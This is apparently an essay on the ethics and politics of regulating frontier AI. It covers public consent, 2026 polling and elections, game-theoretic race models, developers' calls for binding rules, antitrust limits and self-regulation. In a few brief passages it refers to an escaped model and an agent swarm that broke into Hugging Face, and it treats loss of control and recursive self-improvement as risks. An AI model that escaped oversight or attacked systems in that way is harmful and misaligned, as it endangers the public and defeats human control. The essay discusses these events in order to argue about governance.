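AI users are in some ways worse placed than Hume's passenger, who could escape the captain, though only by drowning. Cancelling a chatbot subscription does not reduce a user's danger from an escaped model, so keeping the subscription is no evidence that she accepts that danger.

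Silence can amount to consent under certain conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagined a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks if anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they knew he was asking for their agreement, had time to object, and could have done so easily and with little harm to themselves. None of these conditions holds when a person asks a chatbot for a recipe, and billions of people have never used a chatbot.

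### Whether people would agree if asked

A paramedic acts rightly in treating an unconscious woman without her permission, because she would surely give it if she could. Perhaps developers could likewise rely on hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under fair conditions.

Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Reasonable people might well agree to this test. It is looser than Fried's proposal about normal risks, because her gain needn't be the same freedom to endanger others. Frontier AI might therefore pass, since many people would accept some danger in return for better medicine. But they would hardly accept a system in which developers took few precautions, kept most of the gains and decided for themselves how much danger was tolerable. A farmer in Malawi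 with no internet connection would also need some share of the benefits before anyone could claim that the system worked to her advantage. Hypothetical consent thus supports a rule that is probably quite demanding.

The best-known objection to relying on hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable. That wouldn't give anyone the right to make him sell it for $100 later in the week. Similarly, a developer doesn't have permission to impose a risk on people now just because they would have accepted it under imagined conditions.

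Dworkin allowed that an imaginary agreement can help show that an arrangement is fair. But then its fairness justifies the arrangement, and the agreement is only a way of setting out the reasons. Someone who defends AI rules this way is back to arguing about people's interests and how to share risks and benefits among them. That may be a good argument, but it doesn't supply the permission the taxi driver needed.

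The paramedic also has an excuse that developers lack, because his patient can't answer. If he could safely wake her and ask, he should. He can also be fairly sure what she would say, whereas people differ widely over how much danger they would accept for the chance of a longer life.

### Consent through elections

Häggström's own solution is collective consent. He thinks developers should get democratic approval even if AI caused no catastrophe, because success would cause chaos in the labour market and transform most of society. He wants elections with campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it. He wrote that the world had neither such campaigns nor such voters in August 2025.

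Collective consent could support a ban, a rule or no rule, depending on how people vote, so the argument supports strict rules only if voters choose them. If a well-informed country debated the question and elected a legislature that chose not to regulate developers, it would have met Häggström's conditions.

Simmons has pressed the standard objection that a majority can only consent for itself. If 60 per cent of voters accept a risk, the other 40 per cent have still rejected it. Even a vote for the winning side may not be consent. Simmons gave the example of condemned prisoners whom the state lets choose between a firing squad and lethal injection. Even if they all vote for the firing squad, they haven't consented to being shot. An American who backs the candidate with the less reckless AI policy may likewise only be choosing the lesser evil.

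Simmons seems right that an election doesn't produce the kind of consent that a patient gives her surgeon. But few people think a speed limit is illegitimate because some drivers voted against it. When everyone must live under the same policy, an election gives each person an equal say in choosing it and lets voters replace officials who choose badly.

That kind of control may be what the public really lacks. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish the people who make decisions about an AI system's risks from those who benefit and those who face the danger. People who face the danger without a say depend on the decision-makers, who may come to dominate them. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, domination means living at the mercy of someone else's will, even if that person is kind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described something like it in the Los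 Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) when he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Douglas and colleagues argue that decision-makers who meet their ethical responsibilities can stop this dependence from becoming domination. Many republican theorists would want more, because even conscientious decision-makers would still have unchecked power and may change their minds. Theusch would have more control if a public body could overrule the developers and voters could replace the people who ran it. On this view, his complaint is that he has no share in the decision, which can be remedied without giving him a veto.

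This seems the most promising form of the consent argument, because it supports a publicly authorized rule without requiring everyone's individual consent. But its supporters have given up their original premise, that nobody may put you in grave danger without your own agreement. They can now claim only that nobody may do so without answering to you and the other people at risk.

### What Americans have told pollsters

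In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement didn't define strong buy-in or say which countries' publics had to give it, so a 60 per cent result in an American poll might be enough, or every country might have to hold a vote.

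The signatures do not measure public opinion, because the signatories chose themselves. The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This survey addresses consent more directly than most, although an organization that wanted a ban commissioned it.

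Supporters of regulation more often cite the finding that 80 per cent of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. It comes from a survey of about 3,100 adults that Gallup conducted in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. The other option offered was to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 9 per cent chose it.

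The majority is so large that a small change in wording would not reverse it. But Gallup put AI safety and data security in the same answer, so someone who worried only about stolen passwords would have chosen it along with someone who feared extinction. Gallup also didn't tell respondents how much slower AI would develop, or whether the rules would require developers to publish a document or wait for a licence. The 80 per cent figure shows broad support for having rules, but very little about which rules people want.

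More recent surveys asked directly about control. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60. That fits Bostrom's expectation that older people will be more willing to accept the risk, though young people may instead be more afraid for their careers.

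A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that 62 per cent of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, the share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the Hugging Face breach, so the fear is not just a reaction to this year's news. Majorities in both parties supported stricter regulation, with 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in favour.

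### The November 2026 elections

The American midterm elections came closer than any before them to the kind of election Häggström wanted. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the same total of 56 per cent but describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. The difference matters because a voter angry about her electricity bill may have no opinion about escaped models.

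The clearest votes were on data centres, where opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. A town that turns away a data centre doesn't stop anyone from training a model somewhere else. But the opposition was also about AI itself, as well as water and power. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters didn't want a data centre in their community.

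In another poll, AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm and spoke at an event that Mills covered. His figure is probably so far below 56 per cent because the two pollsters were measuring different things. A voter can call AI, petrol prices and corruption all major factors, but if she has to pick the one that decided her vote, she will most likely pick prices.

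Even voters whose main concern was AI weren't choosing between clear policies. Crowell & Moring list several policies that the winners support. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who won a House seat in California, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Someone who voted Democratic because of AI might have wanted any of these policies, or only lower electricity bills.

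Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI, but that it is still unclear what lawmakers will do with it. At an event Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. This is a fair complaint about domination, but Congress can't determine from it whether to require testing or impose a ban. Voters also had little faith in those who would decide. In the AP-NORC survey, Labow reports, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans.

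### Why a statute comes closer than a poll

Consent is an act that changes what someone else is allowed to do. A patient who tells her sister that she will probably have an operation has expressed an opinion, but she hasn't given her surgeon permission to operate. People who answer a poll also express an opinion without authorizing anything. They respond to a question that somebody else wrote, usually without hearing the case for the other answer. The 2,140 people in the AP-NORC survey may represent American opinion very accurately, but nobody appointed them to decide for everyone else.

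Neither side can use a poll as proof of public consent. Even if 80 per cent of Americans wanted AI at full speed, developers still wouldn't have the public's consent. Nor can supporters of a law cite polls to claim that the public has already authorized the law. But they don't need polls to show that consent is missing, since it is missing unless somebody gave it. Polls are more useful for checking claims about what the public wants. If a developer defends a risky release by saying that most people would gladly take the chance, there is now a good deal of polling evidence against that claim.

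A statute is much closer to an act of consent. Its text is definite, so people can find out which companies it covers and what they must do. Legislators have to vote for or against it, their opponents can propose changes, and voters can later remove them. Legislators can also tighten or repeal a law when they learn more, much as a patient can change her mind before an operation. This matters for AI because permission to release one model shouldn't cover all its successors, whose risks add up. Each citizen still hasn't consented, but a statute gives the people at risk some control over developers and the officials who supervise them.

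A developer could reply that the public has already consented through its elected legislatures. They made the existing law, which mostly allows companies to release what they like, and citizens who object can elect new legislators. This reply would be strong if Congress had debated a safety rule and rejected it, but Congress hasn't voted on any of the main proposals, and most of the law that applies to developers is older than the systems they build. Its inaction might reflect approval, deadlock or slowness. The silence of Simmons's board members counted as agreement only because the chairman had put the question to them.

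An American statute would still give people in other countries no say, which is a much greater problem if the law permits a danger than if it reduces one. If Congress requires developers to test whether their models can help people make dangerous pathogens, a nurse in Nairobi is safer. She might have to wait longer for a useful product, but Congress hasn't put her in any new danger, so she has little reason to object that nobody consulted her. If Congress instead approved a release that had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would be risking her life without her consent, which American voters can't give on her behalf.

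## The developers' own agreement to be bound

A safety law coerces developers, so their consent matters as well as the public's, and in 2026 several of them asked for binding rules. A company that has agreed to a rule, and to the penalty for breaking it, can hardly complain when the state enforces them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each developer agrees to an enforceable safety rule, provided that its rivals must follow it too.
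2. Holding someone to terms they have agreed to doesn't wrong them.
3. Enforcing the rule therefore wrongs none of the developers.

The second premise is familiar from ordinary contracts. If a builder promises to finish a house by June, a court doesn't wrong him by making him pay for finishing in August. The argument would remove the developers' own complaint against the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is good.

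The best-known version of this idea comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small share of the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsmen keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because they would restrain only conscientious people. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and gave taxes as an example. People grumble about taxes but accept that they are compulsory, because voluntary taxes would favour the unscrupulous.

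Hardin asked for agreement only from a majority of the people affected. The argument about developers needs more than a majority, because if four companies accept a rule and a fifth refuses, the fifth has not agreed to be bound.

### A game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to spend several months testing a new model before releasing it. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

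| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A is careless | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B tests, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to frontier developers in July.

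With a fine of f for carelessness, a company that rushes gets 4 − f against a careful rival and 2 − f against a careless one, so testing is better in both cases if f is above 1. If the fine is 1.5, for example, rushing brings 2.5 rather than 3 against a careful rival, and 0.5 rather than 1 against a careless one. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3. Even a company that cared only about itself would have reason to accept the fine, as long as it also applied to its rival.

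The fine has to be larger if the regulator misses some violations, and it has to be above 4 if the regulator detects only a quarter of them. If each company has to spend more than 1 to prove to the regulator that it is being careful, both will prefer the careless outcome they started with.

The case for a fine depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose that a company's best staff would leave after a reckless release, so that each company does best when both are careful. Exchanging the 3s and 4s in the table gives:

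| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A is careless | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A now wants to test if B does, and to rush only if B rushes. If p is the chance that B is careful, A should test when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is above one half. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, A doesn't need the threat of a fine. It only needs enough evidence that B is testing too, which an inspector whom both companies trusted could supply. The law might still require companies to admit the inspector, but a penalty for carelessness would add little.

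Verification can also be enough with the original payoffs if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes every time. A company that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always d, the expected loss is d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), which exceeds the gain when d is above one half. The threat doesn't work if a single release could settle the race, because the careful company would never get the chance to retaliate.

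### What the race models add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the general argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. That definition covers both tables above, since a company in the assurance game also defects if it expects its rival to.

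They identified five things that make cooperation more likely, which the tables help to explain. Four concern the payoffs: mutual care is very good for both companies, mutual carelessness is very bad for both, a careful company loses little when its rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating. The fifth is trust, which matters only in some games. In the original game, a company does better by rushing even if it trusts its rival completely.

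Askell and colleagues also considered why drug companies, which have plenty to gain by being first, don't usually race to the bottom. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive for them. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage in AI, and admitted that this may be false. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. If so, the reward for rushing is smaller than developers think.

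Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model of the race itself. A careless company works s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and close, the model has three zones:

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, the companies do better when everyone is careless, and everyone is.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they do better when everyone is careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
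- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they do better when everyone is careful, and care spreads without outside help.

If skipping precautions lets a company work 1.5 times as fast, the middle zone covers risks from about 33 to 78 per cent. Han and colleagues concluded that regulation raises welfare in that zone, has no effect at higher risks and may do harm at lower ones.

If carelessness carries a 60 per cent risk of losing any gains, and the prize is worth 1 per unit of time when both companies are careful, two careful companies each expect 0.5. Two careless companies finish 1.5 times as fast but have only a 40 per cent chance of keeping their gains, so each expects 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A careless company racing a careful one has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the whole prize, so it expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and its rival gets nothing. The payoffs differ from those in the original game, but the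 incentives are the same.

When the risk is 70 per cent, a careless company racing a careful one expects a payoff of only 0.45, so both companies do best if both are careful. But a careful company still gets nothing if its rival rushes, so it would have to be about 82 per cent sure that its rival would be careful too before choosing care itself. The model's middle zone therefore includes cases where reliable inspection could replace a fine.

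In a longer race, what companies earn along the way matters more than the final prize. Companies that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move do well in such a race, much as they do in the repeated game. In a short race, they have too little time to respond to their rival. Amodei and others think AI systems are starting to speed up the development of their successors. If so, developers may have fewer chances to earn each other's trust.

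The model is seriously limited as a guide to policy because its measure of "social welfare" is the average payoff of the racing companies, which excludes harm to anyone else. At a disaster risk of 30 per cent, two careless companies each have an expected payoff of 0.525, compared with 0.5 for two careful ones. By this measure regulators should leave careless companies alone, though the people a disaster would harm would probably disagree.

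### What developers and their employees asked for in 2026

The games show at most that developers have a reason to agree, which, as Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts implies, is different from agreeing. The argument depends on actual consent, so what the companies have said matters.

Amodei has gone furthest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that Anthropic had backed only disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, but he now wanted rules modelled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

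In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should also slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His three-step plan was for developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

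OpenAI had resisted regulation, but on 9 September it asked for mandatory national rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against. OpenAI wanted the national rules to cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and to exempt open models.

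In July, before Amodei's September essay and OpenAI's request for rules, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). Axios reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI replied that the world will need to slow AI down if development ever accelerates too far.

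The letter is good evidence that people who know the technology well are worried, but it isn't consent by the companies. A nurse who signs a petition can't commit her hospital, or the nurses who didn't sign, to a new safety rule.

Even a chief executive's public statement may mean little, because agreeing that there should be rules is different from agreeing to a particular text. Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan. OpenAI's September document didn't name a federal bill, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

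Still, both companies want independent testing, stronger security and prompt reports of serious incidents, so neither could easily claim that a law requiring those things wronged it. It is less clear whether both want the government to be able to block a release. Amodei does, but Diario TI reports only that OpenAI wants to define the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development.

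Sceptics suspect that the companies don't mean it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company in the original game would do the same. It gets 1 if it slows down alone, so it keeps racing while asking for a rule that would stop everyone. It can still sincerely want that rule, just as someone can sincerely vote for higher taxes without donating to the treasury.

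For the same reason, the statements don't show which game the companies are in. In both tables, each company is better off if its rival is careful, so each has a reason to call for care across the industry. A company that lets evaluators in before its rivals do gives somewhat better evidence that it would be careful if they were, because it exposes its own conduct.

Amodei seems to think the payoffs can change. He describes a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this effect were strong enough, developers would be in the assurance game or an even easier one. But he also considers the race to the bottom very real and is asking for legislation,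 so he evidently doesn't expect the effect to be enough.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, responded that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. If he is right, a company benefits from being careful whatever its rivals do, and developers have no dilemma for a law to solve.

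His reply works best for dangers to the customer. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might fail. A buyer worries about being inside such a car, but a pedestrian in front of it isn't a customer, so they can't punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Customers also can't judge the safety of a complex AI model very well. The model that broke into Hugging Face wasn't on sale, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

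### Why the companies don't simply sign a contract

A supporter of self-regulation can accept the whole argument so far and still see no need for a statute. Developers who agree to be careful can write that into a contract, hire an inspector and set their own penalties. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails.

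In the two-company game, a contract should work quite well. If A rushes while B keeps its promise, B's payoff falls from 3 to 1. If a court made A compensate B for that loss, A would be left with 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise. The state would still use force, but only to uphold an agreement, which even Nozick's minimal state may do.

The immediate obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without hearing the companies' reasons. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that these include agreements among rivals purely to restrict output, and that a court could see a promise to slow down as one. Claims about safety may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding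 among engineers, even though the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. American law generally allows rivals to campaign together for a statute, however, even if they couldn't lawfully agree to its terms among themselves.

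AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, described the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Several officials think no antitrust exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to discuss their concerns and alluded to a 2014 policy that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. But that policy covered technical warnings and doesn't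 settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

Lawyers also disagree about agreements between AI companies to slow down. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is lawful. John Bergmayer, of the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have announced that they were developing safety procedures together, with slower releases only as a side effect.

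Developers might prefer a statute today because antitrust law is an obstacle to safety agreements among them. That doesn't justify a statute, because the state created the obstacle. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or regulators could promise to judge them on their merits, as an article in Lawfare suggests. A libertarian would say that the state can't forbid companies to make a contract and then use the lack of one as a reason to coerce them.

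Even if antitrust law changed, developers would still have trouble verifying each other's compliance, since they won't open their laboratories to competitors. Outside evaluators could inspect them all, and Amodei compares this to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors make a difference only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection holds in the original game, where knowing that a rival is careful only makes cheating safer, but it is weaker in the assurance game, where the evaluators' reports might be all the companies need. In either game, a contract could provide for damages when the evaluators found a breach.

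Withdrawal is harder to deal with, because the parties to a contract can usually cancel it by mutual agreement. If a new technique made rushing so profitable that both companies would get 3.5 by being careless, they could cancel the contract immediately. Neither would have wronged the other, and the people they endangered would have had no say. Such a withdrawal isn't a remote possibility, since some developers have already abandoned voluntary pledges. Under a statute, the companies would have to persuade a legislature to release them.

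If a company supported the statute in 2026 and its rivals gave up something in reliance on its agreement, the company can't fairly withdraw its consent in 2028 once the rule becomes inconvenient. But its consent covers only the terms it accepted. If Congress later adds a licence to a law that required incident reports, the company hasn't agreed to the licence.

### Companies that refuse

Suppose there are five developers, and each careless one takes half a point from every careful one. If all five are careful, each gets 3. If one refuses to sign and gets 4 by rushing, the other four get 2.5, still more than the 2 they would get if everyone rushed. If a second refuses, the remaining three get 2 and gain nothing from the agreement. If a third refuses, the last two get 1.5 and are worse off than with no agreement.

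They could guard against this by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refused would then get 2 instead of 4, so it should sign. But this condition gives each company a veto, which it could use to demand special terms. The condition also doesn't help with a company that sincerely believes the rule is unnecessary, as Zuckerberg may.

For developers who accept regulation, one of the main attractions of a statute is that it can also bind those who refuse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as favouring regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But the argument from consent fails for those companies, because it relies on the claim that nobody is compelled without having agreed to it, and Anthropic can't agree on Meta's behalf.

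Supporters might appeal to fairness instead. A company that refuses to be bound still benefits from the others' care, so perhaps it should have to do its share. Nozick answered arguments like this with a well-known example in which neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street with music and stories. He thought that even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, you have no duty to give up a day when your turn comes for a scheme you never joined. A company could likewise say that it never asked its rivals to be careful.

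The reply is weaker when the careless company puts other people in danger. Someone who won't play records for the neighbours only withholds a benefit, but someone who plays them at full volume all night disturbs people who never joined either. A supporter of the rule can therefore argue that, whatever a refusing company owes its rivals, it endangers people such as the nurse who might catch an engineered disease. That may justify compulsion, but the justification would be harm to third parties, not the company's consent.

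Future companies raise the same problem. A developer founded in 2029 can't have agreed to a law from 2027. Its founders might be said to accept the law tacitly, since they know about it and could easily start another kind of business. They are much freer to refuse than Hume's passenger at sea. But this argument assumes that the state had the right to set those terms. If a mayor announced that anyone who opened a bookshop thereby agreed to censorship, opening one wouldn't make the censorship legitimate.

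### Agreements that harm everyone else

Even unanimous agreement among developers may not be enough to justify regulation. Two petrol stations on the same road could face the same payoffs as in the original table. If both keep their prices high, they get 3 each. If one cuts its price, it takes the other's customers and gets 4, and if both cut, they get 2 each. Both stations would happily agree to a fine for cutting prices because it would leave them better off, but drivers would pay more for petrol. Askell and colleagues use price wars to make the same point, that competition can be bad for companies and good for everyone else.

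An agreement can also make products worse. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers a total of about $1 billion after they had worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Their agreement harmed the people who had to breathe the fumes. Developers in the lowest zone of Han's model would have a similar reason to agree on less testing.

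The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and crush new companies with expenses that only established ones could afford. Large developers' support for a rule does not rebut this argument, and might even be evidence for it.

A safety rule differs from a cartel in how it affects people outside the agreement. A duty to test whether models can help users make dangerous pathogens protects those people, and it would be worth having even if it gave developers no relief from competition. A rule that delayed the release of every new model by six months is harder to judge, because it would give evaluators time to work but also spare developers six months of competition. Its supporters would have to show that the tests need that long.

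## How self-regulation works and how it has fared in other industries

Under self-regulation, developers write their own safety rules. Supporters expect these rules to be better than an agency's, partly because companies know their own systems better than any official does. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman want a strong role for government but agree that it lacks this knowledge. They also point out that industries have solved hard technical problems without government. American railway companies, for example, agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signals.

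Companies can also revise their rules faster than regulators can. A developer can fix a flawed test within weeks, whereas an agency may need a year or more to amend a regulation. Speed matters because the science is unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in June that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement or even a model's ability to help with biological weapons. A law that required today's tests might oblige developers to keep running them after better ones existed.

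Self-regulation also lets companies try different methods. Suppose five developers each have their own test of whether a model helps people make pathogens. If one test misses requests that a user splits across several conversations, a rival's test may catch them, and the first company can copy it. If the state had required all five to use the first test, they would all miss those requests and might not notice.

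Finally, a careless company can lose people's trust long before a court rules against it. Customers can switch to a rival, investors can sell, and researchers with several job offers can leave. Customers mostly look after themselves, but staff often care about strangers as well, so the fear of losing staff may protect third parties more than the fear of losing customers does.

Many supporters of self-regulation also argue on principle that the state should leave a company alone if it has harmed no one. A safety statute makes a developer with a spotless record pay for inspections because of what some other developer might do. Under self-regulation, each company faces only the restrictions it has accepted.

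This claim is a good reason to make the state prove that a kind of business is dangerous before regulating it, and to drop the rules if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But it doesn't protect a company that is endangering people, just as it doesn't protect someone who stacks dynamite against a neighbor's fence.

### How an industry polices itself

If those five developers set up a safety body, they would first have to write a standard. It could require a result, such as a model that refuses nearly all requests for help with pathogens, or a procedure, such as having a team that tests whether the model refuses them. Companies find it easier to agree on procedures, but a company can follow a procedure without becoming any safer. The five would also have to find wording that the least careful of them would sign. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers' expertise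 to inform the rules but objects to letting companies that might benefit from weak oversight write them.

Someone then has to check compliance. Having each company report on itself is cheapest. Companies could inspect their rivals and would be better informed than most outsiders, but they might learn each other's secrets. Hired auditors are more discreet, though they may hesitate to fail a client. The body could also employ its own inspectors, which costs more and works only if members give them access.

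If the inspectors find a violation, the body can warn the company privately, publish its name, fine it or expel it. Expulsion is a strange penalty for a safety body, because it frees the worst company from the rules. It deters violations only if members get valuable benefits that outsiders can't. Members can also leave by choice. If compliance costs a company $50 million a year, it has a financial reason to stay only if leaving would cost more than that in lost customers, higher insurance premiums or trouble with the government.

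Scholars disagree about whether such a body needs formal penalties. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe three ways it might work without them. Chief executives may be ashamed to perform badly in front of their peers, companies may come to share new values, and companies may learn at meetings about methods that both save money and reduce harm. But careless companies may join to benefit from the other members' good reputation, and members may sign the code without doing what it requires. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies may free ride, since a company that does nothing still benefits if the industry's reputation improves.

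### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to punish carelessness only where punishment helps. They used the race model in which careless companies work faster but may lose their gains in a disaster. Before the race, each of two companies may pledge to be careful, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. If a company then breaks its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows its work. A company that openly refuses to pledge suffers no penalty.

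Suppose again that carelessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Two careful companies each expect a payoff of 0.5 and two careless ones each expect 0.3, while a careless company racing a careful one expects 0.6. With pledges, neither company is tempted to refuse to pledge, because a sensible rival will be careful only if both have pledged. If one refuses, both rush and each expects 0.3 rather than 0.5.

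You could still pledge and then cheat. But suppose the penalty cancels your extra speed from the start. You then finish level with your rival and share the prize, with only a 40 per cent chance of keeping your share:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Keeping the pledge brings 0.5, so it is the best choice.

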